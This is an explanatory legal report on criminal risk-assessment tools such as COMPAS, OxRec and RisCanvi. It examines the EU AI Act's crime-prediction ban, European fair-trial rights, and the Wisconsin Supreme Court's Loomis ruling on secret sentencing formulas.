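Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must complete a fundamental-rights assessment describing whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what the body will do if harm occurs. It must send the results to the regulator but need not publish them. If a prison service had written that its tool might work poorly for women, the assessment could help a woman contesting her score make her case, provided she could obtain it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets authorities reuse parts of their data-protection assessments, so they may write less new material.

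Providers and public bodies must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Law-enforcement systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can see, and their entries omit the summary of the fundamental-rights assessment. High-risk tools in the justice category go into the public section. A defence lawyer could therefore look up the software that helps a judge find precedents, but not the probation service's reoffending tool.

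Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights are in a better position than the lawyer because they can obtain documents about a system when they need them for their work. Since the 2026 amendments, they have had to ask the regulator, which can request the documents from the provider or the authority using the system.

### When each part applies

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

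| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban in Article 5(1)(d) | February 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2025 |
| Registration | August 2, 2026 on paper, but December 2, 2027 in practice |
| Classification, oversight, logs, notice and rights assessment, for new systems | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties, for public authorities' existing systems | August 2, 2030, or earlier after a significant change in design |

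The amendment did not postpone the article on registration. But that article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the same rules.

Whether a system counts as existing depends on when the provider first supplied that model in the EU. If a company sold a tool for predicting reoffending to one prison service in 2026, another could buy the same unchanged tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. RisCanvi, in use since 2009, would also have until then unless the Catalan authorities significantly redesigned it. The ban has no such grace period, so it also covers existing systems.

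### Does "solely" empty the ban?

Fair Trials, a criminal justice NGO, campaigned with other groups for a complete ban on predicting individuals' crimes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a much wider ban than the one finally adopted. It covered reoffending and predictions based on past criminal behaviour, and would probably have banned scores at sentencing and in prison. The final text, agreed with member states, added the word "solely" and the exception for human assessments. The groups object that "solely" makes the ban easy for police to avoid.

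The campaigners point out that few police tools use only personal traits. A force can add arrests or crime reports and argue that the prediction has another basis. The added data may also repeat the original problem, since arrests partly reflect where police patrol. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise describes the conditions as a high threshold.

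The European Commission says that any element other than a person's traits must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. Adding a trivial variable would not be enough, nor would having an official sign a prediction based only on traits. The Court of Justice was also concerned about circumvention in *SCHUFA*, so it would probably support this approach.

This addresses the worry about token additions better than the worry about arrests. A clerk can verify that an arrest happened, but the arrest record alone doesn't prove that the person committed the crime. Someone with many police stops and arrests but no conviction could still end up on a list that passes the Commission's test.

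The objection that the ban hardly touches reoffending scores is right. The best defence of regulating these scores instead of banning them is that judges and parole boards have to estimate risk somehow, and regulated scores may be better than guesswork. But this defence relies on the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which don't yet apply.

The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, around 44,000 times a year, and the European Commission cited it when describing the benefits of crime prediction for law enforcement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation later found that OxRec had misjudged that risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broken privacy law. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so people with OxRec scores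 benefited from a national investigation and existing privacy law.

The Future of Privacy Forum reported that about a year after the Commission issued its guidelines, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans. The first ruling on what "solely" means may come from a criminal case in which police stopped someone because of a list. Even if the court ruled that the list violated the ban, national law would determine whether the prosecution could still use evidence from the stop.

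## What does the right to a fair hearing require when a score is used?

Fair-hearing rights apply whether a machine makes the decision or, as is usual, a judge makes it after consulting a score. A defendant must be able to see and dispute the material that matters to the decision, and the court must answer his main objections. How much more he can demand depends on the stage of the case and on how much the decision relies on the score. Neither of the two main European courts has given a leading judgment on a criminal risk score, so lawyers have to argue from rulings about other kinds of data.

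### Which article governs which stage

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member of the Council of Europe, including the UK. Anyone who has exhausted the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, also binds Canada and the United States, though the US ratified it on terms that stop defendants from enforcing it directly in American courts.

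| Stage | European Convention | EU Charter, where EU law applies | UN covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and detention before trial | Article 5(3) and 5(4) | Article 47 | Article 9(3) and 9(4) |
| Trial | Article 6 | Articles 47 and 48 | Article 14 |
| Sentencing | Article 6, mostly without the presumption of innocence | Articles 47 and 48(2) | Article 14, including an appeal against sentence |
| Release from an open-ended sentence | Article 5(4) | Article 47 | Article 9(4) |

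Article 5(4) of the European Convention entitles anyone in custody to have a court decide speedily whether the detention is lawful. The Strasbourg court requires equality of arms at these hearings, meaning that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case without substantial disadvantage. In *Garcia Alva v. Germany* (2001), it found a violation because prosecutors had withheld statements from the defence lawyer that the judge had relied on. By the same reasoning, if a European judge detained Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant, because he was in band 4, his lawyer should get the sheet that lists the missed hearing. An EU directive of 2012 also requires the authorities to hand over documents essential to challenging a detention, so the EU Charter applies too.

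A hearing within days of the arrest leaves no time for an expert to study how the score is calculated, so Article 5(4) is more useful for challenging a false entry in the data than a doubtful weight in the formula. But the Strasbourg court expects a judge who refuses release to give reasons specific to the person, not general and abstract ones. A risk band only describes how often people in a group fail, so a judge who gave "band 5" as the sole reason for detention would probably not meet this requirement.

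Article 6 applies to the trial and until the court has fixed the sentence. It entitles the accused to question witnesses against him. If a probation officer's impression of a man's attitudes raised his score, his lawyer could ask to question her about it. It is an open question whether the defence could examine the software in the same way. The University of Luxembourg's *AI in law enforcement and criminal justice contexts* (2025) suggests that "witness" might come to include a system's source code, developer or operator. The paper discusses a 2021 resolution in which the European Parliament called for a new legal framework, including access for affected people to the analysis and its conclusions. The AI Act took up several of the resolution's other proposals, but EU legislators have not yet adapted criminal procedure.

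Prisoners are less well protected. Article 6 usually doesn't cover parole, although someone serving a life or other open-ended sentence can rely on Article 5(4) when release depends on risk. Whether Article 6 covers prison leave depends largely on whether national law treats leave as a right or a favour. In *Boulois v. Luxembourg* (2012), the Strasbourg court held that Article 6 did not apply because Luxembourg law gave prisoners no right to leave.

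Article 14 of the European Convention prohibits discrimination (Article 14 of the covenant is the one on fair trials). It applies only together with another Convention right, but a score that affects custody easily meets that condition because custody falls under Article 5. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the Strasbourg court accepted statistics as initial evidence of indirect discrimination, so the government had to justify the difference. A defendant could try the same approach against a tool that adds points for living in a poor neighbourhood, without having to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

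### Why the presumption of innocence fits a forecast badly

The presumption of innocence concerns an accusation about the past. The prosecution must prove that the accused committed a particular offence, and any reasonable doubt counts in his favour. A risk score estimates how often people like Mr Pruitt are arrested again, without accusing him of anything. Nobody can prove or disprove that he would be one of them, and if the judge detains him, nobody will ever find out.

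The European Convention allows some forecasting of future offences. Under Article 5(1)(c), a state may detain a suspect "when it is reasonably considered necessary to prevent his committing an offence". In the Strasbourg court's view, the presumption of innocence largely stops applying after a conviction, unless the sentencing judge in effect punishes the person for other, unproved offences. In EU law, the Court of Justice held in *DK* (2019) that the directive on the presumption of innocence doesn't govern the burden of proof when a court decides whether to keep a suspect in custody.

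The presumption of innocence is a stronger objection to some of a tool's inputs. The Public Safety Assessment, the US bail tool, adds a point for a pending charge, though the person is still presumed innocent of it. If a jury later acquits him, the charge will already have counted against him at the bail hearing. A defender of the tool could reply that the point records only the existence of a charge, and that people with pending charges do miss court more often. The objection is stronger against tools that count arrests ending in acquittal, because the Strasbourg court protects acquitted people from officials who later treat them as guilty. The objection probably wouldn't help a prisoner at an English parole hearing, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Pearce* (2023) that the Parole Board may consider unproven allegations when it assesses risk, provided its procedure is fair.

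The right to liberty is usually the better argument against a forecast. In *Fardon v. Australia* (2010), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated Article 9 of the covenant when Queensland kept a man in prison as dangerous after his sentence had ended. The Committee described predicted dangerousness as an inherently problematic basis for detention because it rests on opinion, not factual evidence. The Strasbourg court held in *Ilijkov v. Bulgaria* (2001) that a state may not make detainees prove that they should be released. A law that required judges to detain anyone in bands 5 and 6 who could not show that they were safe would therefore break Article 5, however accurate the bands were.

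### Data the defence could not test

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned a man whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The conviction rested decisively on a finding that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the courts held was used only by the organisation's members. Turkey's intelligence service had taken the data from the app's server and kept them for months before passing them to the judicial authorities. Mr Yalçınkaya received officials' reports on the data, but never the raw data.

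The Strasbourg court held that the fair-trial rules apply to electronic evidence in the same way as to other evidence. The authorities must disclose any material they hold that might be relevant, even if the prosecution considers it irrelevant. They may withhold some of it, for instance to protect national security, and they need not hand over a huge dataset in full. But the procedure must then make up for the disadvantage to the defence.

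The Turkish courts did little to make up for Mr Yalçınkaya's lack of access to the data. They never explained why he couldn't have the data, and didn't respond to his request for independent experts to examine them or to his argument that the intelligence service's lists of users were inconsistent. The appeal court requested the content of his messages but gave judgment before it arrived. The courts also accepted that only members used ByLock, although anyone could download it from public app stores and websites for about two years. The European Court of Human Rights held that when the defence can't test evidence itself, national courts must give questions of reliability "the most searching scrutiny".

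The Strasbourg court found the trial unfair even though it did not find that the data about him were wrong. Records from phone companies also showed that his phone had connected to ByLock, and the court saw no sufficient reason to doubt this. Türkiye's Court of Cassation had reasoned that the missing messages would not have changed the result, but the Strasbourg judges objected that this considered only the outcome, not the fairness of the procedure. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for someone contesting a score, because they can complain of an unfair procedure without first proving that the score is wrong.

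About 8,500 similar applications were pending when the European Court of Human Rights ruled, according to its press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The court has since found that Türkiye violated the fair-trial rights of another 239 people, Courthouse News reported in *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025).

Suppose a European judge sentences Mr Pruitt to prison, partly because a tool with secret weights has placed him in its top band. He has the report but not the answers or weights behind it, much as Mr Yalçınkaya had reports without the data. He could ask for the answers and the weights. If the court upheld the vendor's secrecy, he could ask it to appoint an independent expert to check the calculation. Article 6 doesn't oblige courts to order every expert report a party wants, so the judge could refuse, but would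 have to explain why. The Strasbourg court also allows national courts to expect specific reasons for a request. Mr Pruitt would give a much better reason by saying "The jail's log shows I was in custody on the day I supposedly missed court, and I need to know what that entry added" than by expressing a general distrust of algorithms.

The comparison is weaker where the score mattered less. The ByLock data decided whether Mr Yalçınkaya was guilty, whereas a risk score usually affects the sentence and is one item among several. The Strasbourg court considers how important the undisclosed material was and whether the proceedings were fair overall. If the judge had written that she would have passed the same sentence without the score, the government would have a good answer. Mr Pruitt could reply that this repeats the Court of Cassation's mistake, but that would be convincing only if her reasons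 showed that she had in fact relied heavily on the score.

### Software that changes its own criteria

In the second ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a 2022 judgment on air passenger records, the Court of Justice required that a judge be able to examine the criteria police use to select passengers. A Belgian human-rights organisation had challenged the national law implementing the EU's passenger-records directive. The Court upheld the directive but narrowed it considerably, partly because of the number of mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, when officials checked the people the software had picked out, at least five in six were wrong matches.

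The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined", and the Court of Justice held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. The prohibition covers changes to the criteria and to their weights (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges also worried that it might be impossible to understand why a program had selected someone. According to another Verfassungsblog (2023) article, they linked this worry to Article 47 of the Charter, since a person who can't learn the reason for a match may have no effective way to challenge it in court.

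Commentators disagree about how far the prohibition goes. Rotenberg (2022) read it as banning machine-learning techniques that make decisions about people from statistical inferences. The first Verfassungsblog article calls the exact scope debatable. A narrower reading, which covers only tools that revise their own weights, seems to fit the wording better. A developer can use machine learning to find the best weights and then fix them, so that the finished tool can't change them by itself. On this reading, tools like the Public Safety Assessment, whose owners publish fixed weights, would be unaffected. A European prison that copied Michigan's pilot, in which software continuously receives updated data about prisoners, would have a problem only if the software also revised its own weights.

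The reasoning about opacity could apply to more criminal scores than the prohibition does, because a defendant can't understand a formula that a vendor keeps secret any more than one that is too complex to follow. He could therefore argue that Article 47 entitles him to a judge who can find out why the tool rated him as high risk. The Charter probably applies, because the EU's Law Enforcement Directive governs the data behind the score. Governments would answer that software selects airline passengers before anyone suspects them, while a defendant already has a lawyer and a hearing. That distinction is fair, but the hearing is of limited use if the judge doesn't know how the tool produced the score.

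### What national courts have decided

European courts have made few rulings on criminal risk scores, and the main ones concern how much weight a score may carry rather than access to its formula. Most of the countries that Fair Trials' *Law and Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined had no specific rules on AI in criminal justice, so judges there rely on general principles of fairness.

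Germany has the clearest rule. In 2010 its highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that a standardised prediction instrument can indicate a person's baseline risk but can't replace an expert's detailed analysis of the individual. The case concerned preventive detention, which lets courts keep dangerous offenders in custody after their sentences. Under this rule, a defendant can appeal if the trial court based its prognosis on a score alone. The rule helps less if the expert mentions the score and adds a few paragraphs about the person's life.

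Courts in England and Wales have ruled on risk assessments as a whole but have largely not examined the OASys formula. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Lang* (2005) that a judge deciding whether an offender is dangerous should be guided by the risk assessment in a pre-sentence report, but is not bound by it. A judge who is thinking of departing from the assessment should let both sides address the point. This gives some protection to a defendant with a low score. If the score is wrongly high and the judge intends to follow the report, the judge does not have to give any warning, so the defendant's lawyer has to raise the matter unprompted.

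Prisoners have a stronger ruling in *Osborn* (2013), where the UK Supreme Court held that the Parole Board must hold an oral hearing whenever fairness requires one, for instance when important facts are in dispute. A prisoner who says that staff wrongly recorded a violent incident in his OASys assessment has a good claim to a hearing at which he can question them. The ruling is less useful to a prisoner who accepts the facts but objects to the weight the score gives them, because the staff at the hearing are unlikely to know how the formula works.

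Catalan prisoners who are refused leave can appeal to a specialist prison judge, but no prominent ruling seems to have settled whether they may inspect RisCanvi's weights. They could cite Article 24 of the Spanish constitution, under which nobody may be left without a defence. A ruling from outside criminal law may also help them. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency foundation, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity.

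The leading Dutch ruling also comes from outside criminal proceedings. It concerned SyRI, a government system that combined data from different agencies to identify people at higher risk of committing fraud, including benefit fraud. In 2020 the Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, so the judges couldn't verify how the system worked. They did not rule on the claim that SyRI also violated the right to a fair trial.

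Dutch courts may soon have to consider the right to a fair hearing because of OxRec, a reoffending tool that the national justice inspectorate criticised in February 2026. Probation staff had used it since 2018 to advise prosecutors and judges (Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, 2026). *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) reports that the tool's formulas had been swapped, so it scored suspects with the formula for prisoners and prisoners with the one for suspects (NL Times, 2026). The inspectorate calculated that the swap led to misjudged risk in about a quarter of recommendations. It also objected that OxRec relied on old data from Swedish prisoners. The tool's developer, Seena Fazel, disputes this and says that researchers revised the model for the Dutch population and published the results.

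The inspectorate mainly worried that the tool had underestimated risk, which would have favoured defendants. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the probation service could not rule out that some people had received longer sentences because of OxRec, but considered it very unlikely. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that there were no known cases of people demonstrably receiving heavier punishment because of algorithmic estimates. The absence of known cases is weak reassurance, because a defendant who saw only his result had no reason to suspect that it came from the wrong formula. A lawyer with the client's answers and the published model might have found the mistake by recalculating the score, but it went unnoticed until an inspection.

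The probation service stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026. A person whose case is still open can now give a court the kind of specific reason that the European Court of Human Rights expects, and ask for a recalculation. Challenging the score will be harder for someone whose sentence is final. Dutch law reopens a final judgment mainly when a new fact would probably have led to an acquittal or a conviction under a lighter provision, so a mistake that only lengthened the sentence probably wouldn't qualify.

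### The Council of Europe's texts on AI

The Council of Europe has adopted two texts that address this kind of problem, but neither gives a defendant an enforceable right today. The first, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024), offers governments guidance on AI in prisons and probation. It recommends that the logic and results of these systems be explainable "at a reasonable level", and that people have access to human review and an effective complaints procedure. It also recommends regular testing by independent evaluators, which might have exposed the swapped OxRec formulas years earlier.

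Point 20 of the recommendation could be the most useful in court. Under it, professionals, not software, should make the decisions that follow from a risk assessment, and should use its results "only for risk management". Read literally, this lets a probation service use a score to plan supervision but stops a judge from using it to decide how much punishment someone deserves. Governments could answer that protecting the public through a longer sentence is also risk management. The recommendation isn't binding, but the Strasbourg court has often used the European Prison Rules, which aren't binding either, to interpret the European Convention.

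The second text is the AI convention, a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. Article 14 requires states to ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system". This wording is much broader than the data-protection rules on solely automated decisions, and would cover a judge's decision that relied substantially on a score. Where appropriate, people should also be able to contest the use of the system itself. But the duty applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require a remedy, and must be consistent with its domestic legal system, so governments keep considerable discretion.

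Both texts apply only to AI, which they define much as the AI Act does, so they may not cover simpler tools. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article in a Dutch law journal, reports that the Dutch inspectorate applied the AI Act's definition and classified OxRec as an AI system, but not STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007, which probation staff also use. Two people assessed by the same probation service could therefore have different rights under the treaty.

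The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the UK, the US and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

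## Why did the Wisconsin Supreme Court allow a secret formula at sentencing?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought that Eric Loomis could challenge his risk score well enough without seeing the formula, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the court held that due process lets a judge consider a COMPAS score within certain limits. It ordered written warnings to accompany the score, but did not give Loomis the formula or a new sentence.

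### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Loomis with five offences in early 2013 because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account at sentencing.

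Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. The assessment rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that the corrections department did not intend the scores to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in "determining the appropriate sentence".

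Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He also found the prosecution's account of the shooting more consistent with the facts than Loomis's, and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

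Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and called an expert, David Thompson. Thompson testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that judges who used it that way ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone was. He also said the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request. He said he had used the scores to corroborate his other findings, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

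The Wisconsin Department of Corrections could have answered Thompson's question about the comparison group. According to its staff notice *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the department had until then used the company's national groups. The people in those groups came from New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California, not Wisconsin.

### The right to accurate information

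Loomis mainly argued that he couldn't check whether his score was accurate. Defendants in Wisconsin have a due-process right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to review the presentence report. Loomis relied on two precedents in which courts had kept reports from defendants.

In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had sentenced a man to death partly because of a confidential section of the presentence report. The US Supreme Court held that this violated due process because the man had no chance to deny or explain the information. Florida had argued that people would not provide information without confidentiality, but the Court considered reliability more important. In *Skaff* (1989), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals extended the principle to ordinary sentences. The trial court in a cocaine case had let the defense lawyer read the presentence report but told him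 not to show it to his client. The appeals court reasoned that no one was better placed than the defendant to find mistakes in the report.

Loomis compared the COMPAS formula to the information withheld in those cases. The company behind COMPAS treated the formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how the tool weighed its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis could at least review and challenge his scores, while the earlier defendants had no chance to refute the information the judges relied on. Loomis and Judge Horne also had the same copy of the assessment, which listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's criminal history, including twelve earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Loomis could check those answers and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

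The court was right that the secrecy in *Gardner* was different, because there the judge knew something the defendant did not, while in *Loomis* neither knew the formula. But their shared ignorance is a poor reason to trust the score. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court misapplied *Skaff*, which depended on whether the defendant could find out if the report contained misinformation. On Freeman's view, Loomis could not, no matter how much of the report he had read.

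Freeman's objection is convincing about how the score is calculated, but less so about the facts used to calculate it. A list like Loomis's might have let Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant, spot his wrongly recorded missed hearing, but it would not have let him show that correcting the error would lower his score.

Even the list of facts was probably incomplete. The full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, many of them for the separate needs scales. According to the company's 2015 guide, which Freeman quotes, the violence score is a weighted sum of five items: age, age at arrest, history of violence, vocational education and history of noncompliance. The company did not publish the weights. A list confined to criminal history would leave out vocational education, so Loomis could check all the facts behind that score only if the rest of the presentence report contained them.

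The table sets out what Loomis could contest, using the five targets from earlier in the report.

| Target | Could Loomis contest it? |
|---|---|
| Input data | Largely, because he had the 21 answers about his record |
| Arithmetic | No, because he could not redo the calculation |
| Weights | No, because the company kept them secret |
| Validity for people like him | Only by citing studies from other states |
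| The judge's use of the score | Yes, with support from his expert and the department's own warning |

The evidence on validity was mixed. Loomis cited a 2007 study for California's prison department, which found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general reoffending scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 on the AUC (area under the curve), but the violence scale did not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1.

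The justices also cited Lansing's *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study* (2012), which found an AUC of 0.71 among people on probation. In her separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson misread this as "71% accuracy". An AUC of 0.71 means the tool ranks people moderately well, but it does not measure how many of those rated high risk went on to reoffend.

The court said it was "not in a position to evaluate" the research. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the test that American courts apply to scientific evidence at trial, but the court did not consider that argument because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. As a result, no judge at any level decided whether COMPAS worked well enough to use on people in Wisconsin.

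### The right to an individual sentence

Loomis also argued that using a score based on group data deprived him of a sentence based on his own case. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. It noted that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never been violent. The court said that letting a score determine the sentence would create a due-process problem.

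But the justices thought that a score used alongside other information could help a judge tailor a sentence. The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with an actuarial score in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

To weigh a risk score properly, a judge needs to know what it has already counted. Judge Horne said that Loomis's high scores "reinforced" what his record suggested. But COMPAS derives its risk scores mostly from the person's criminal record, so a man with twelve arrests will tend to score high because of them. A judge who treats the score as independent evidence counts those arrests twice. Without knowing the formula's weights, the judge can't tell how much of the score is new information.

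### The gender argument

Loomis's last due-process argument was that COMPAS took his gender into account. The parties could not agree on how, because the formula was secret. Loomis believed being male raised the score. The state's lawyers said everyone answered the same questions and the tool then ranked men against men and women against women. The department's 2016 notice and the company's guide both describe separate groups for men and women, so the state was probably right about the ranking.

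The court held that using gender made the tool more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that accuracy was not a discriminatory purpose. It also held that Loomis had not proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that Judge Horne had actually relied on gender. It took that test from *Harris* (2010), in which a father complained that a judge had criticised him for being unemployed while his child's mother worked.

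The accuracy argument does not fit separate rankings well. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers and get the same raw score. If men's raw scores are generally higher, as their reoffending rates suggest, she will rank higher among women than he does among men and get a higher decile, although women reoffend less. If the state was right, Loomis probably benefited from the practice he challenged, and a woman would have had a stronger complaint.

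The court noted that Loomis didn't argue that the tool violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument might have helped him more. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court relied on equal protection to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though the state had statistics to justify the difference.

### What judges may and may not do with a score

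The court let sentencing judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, and to set the conditions of probation and supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. It also may not be the deciding factor in judging whether community supervision would work. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

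Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give the judge five cautions:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
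- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- The developers intended COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Judge Horne hadn't seen these cautions when he sentenced Loomis. The court excused this because the presentence report had described the score's main limits and because he had given the score "little or no weight". That reading is generous, since he cited the score at the hearing when he ruled out probation.

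### Prison or supervision: the same question twice

The rules seem to forbid and allow the same thing. A judge may not use a risk score to decide whether to send a defendant to prison, but may use it to assess whether the defendant could be safely supervised in the community. For many defendants these are a single decision, because a judge who rejects supervision will usually choose prison.

The rules could be reconciled by letting a score count only in the defendant's favour, to keep low-risk people out of prison. That would fit the court's stated worry that prison can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend, but not its decision to uphold Loomis's sentence, since the judge had cited high scores as a reason against probation.

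The court allowed a score to contribute to the decision as long as it was not "determinative", a word it did not define. Suppose a Wisconsin judge thinks that Mr Pruitt's record would justify either probation or a few months in jail, and she chooses jail because of his high COMPAS score. His record independently supports the sentence, because she could lawfully have imposed it without the score, even though the score made the difference. The rule against using a score to determine whether someone is locked up should probably prevent this, but a lawyer for the state could argue that the score was only one factor among many.

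Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately because she thought the majority had not clearly separated considering COMPAS from relying on it. In her view, a judge may consider it but may not rely on it, and she quoted dictionary definitions to distinguish the two. Her definition of considering a factor includes weighing it. But weighing a factor would be pointless if it could never change the decision.

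Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any tool they considered, so that an appeal court would have something to review. A judge would probably struggle to do this well for a secret formula, and she admitted that the Supreme Court had struggled too. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked, and got few answers. The company had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason, although Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

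### Where Wisconsin found its rule

The court borrowed part of its compromise from the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, which put him in the high-risk category. The judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

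All five Indiana justices upheld the sentence. They held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that it may not determine the overall length of a sentence. But a judge may use it when deciding how the person will serve that sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. The justices pointed out that an assessor's opinion of someone's attitudes might differ from the judge's. They also quoted the LSI-R manual's statement that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

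The distinction is easier to apply in Indiana, at least in principle. A judge can first set a six-year term without the score, then use the score to help decide how many of those years to suspend. The score may still affect how long the person spends in prison, but it does so at an identifiable step. The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted the restriction on using scores to set a sentence's length and also barred judges from using them to decide whether to imprison someone, which rules out much of the use that Indiana allowed.

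Malenchik received less information than Loomis. His lawyer complained that the defence never got the scoring sheets, but the Indiana court thought it was enough that the result appeared in the presentence report. Malenchik could offer contrary evidence or question how the officer had administered the test, but without the sheets he would have had trouble finding a wrong answer. He also objected that the tool counted family problems and economic status. The court replied that Indiana law already required presentence reports to cover such matters.

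The Indiana rule can also hurt people with low scores. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), the court heard the case of a man convicted of child molesting on the same day it decided *Malenchik*. He wanted his relatively low LSI-R score to count as a mitigating circumstance. *Malenchik* did not allow that, although a defendant may still use a low score to ask for a suspended sentence.

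### Do the warnings protect anyone?

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that the cautions won't make judges appropriately sceptical. A judge learns that studies have "raised questions" about race, but not which studies or how serious the problem is. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, for example, had reported large racial differences in error rates. The judge therefore can't tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. The comment also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, and suggests excluding tools with secret methods.

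Freeman adds that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they have evidence that it is wrong. She also compares the cautions to telling jurors to forget something they have heard. That comparison is a little unfair, because the court asked judges to give the score limited weight rather than forget it, and trained judges routinely treat other evidence that way.

Later research complicates the prediction that judges will follow the tool. In the bail and sentencing studies discussed earlier, judges frequently went against it. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), an undergraduate thesis using Wisconsin prison data, found no link on average between a higher COMPAS level and a longer sentence. This is consistent with judges obeying the ban on using scores to set severity, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused it, since judges may never have paid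 much attention to the scores. Averages can also hide individual cases in which a score mattered a great deal.

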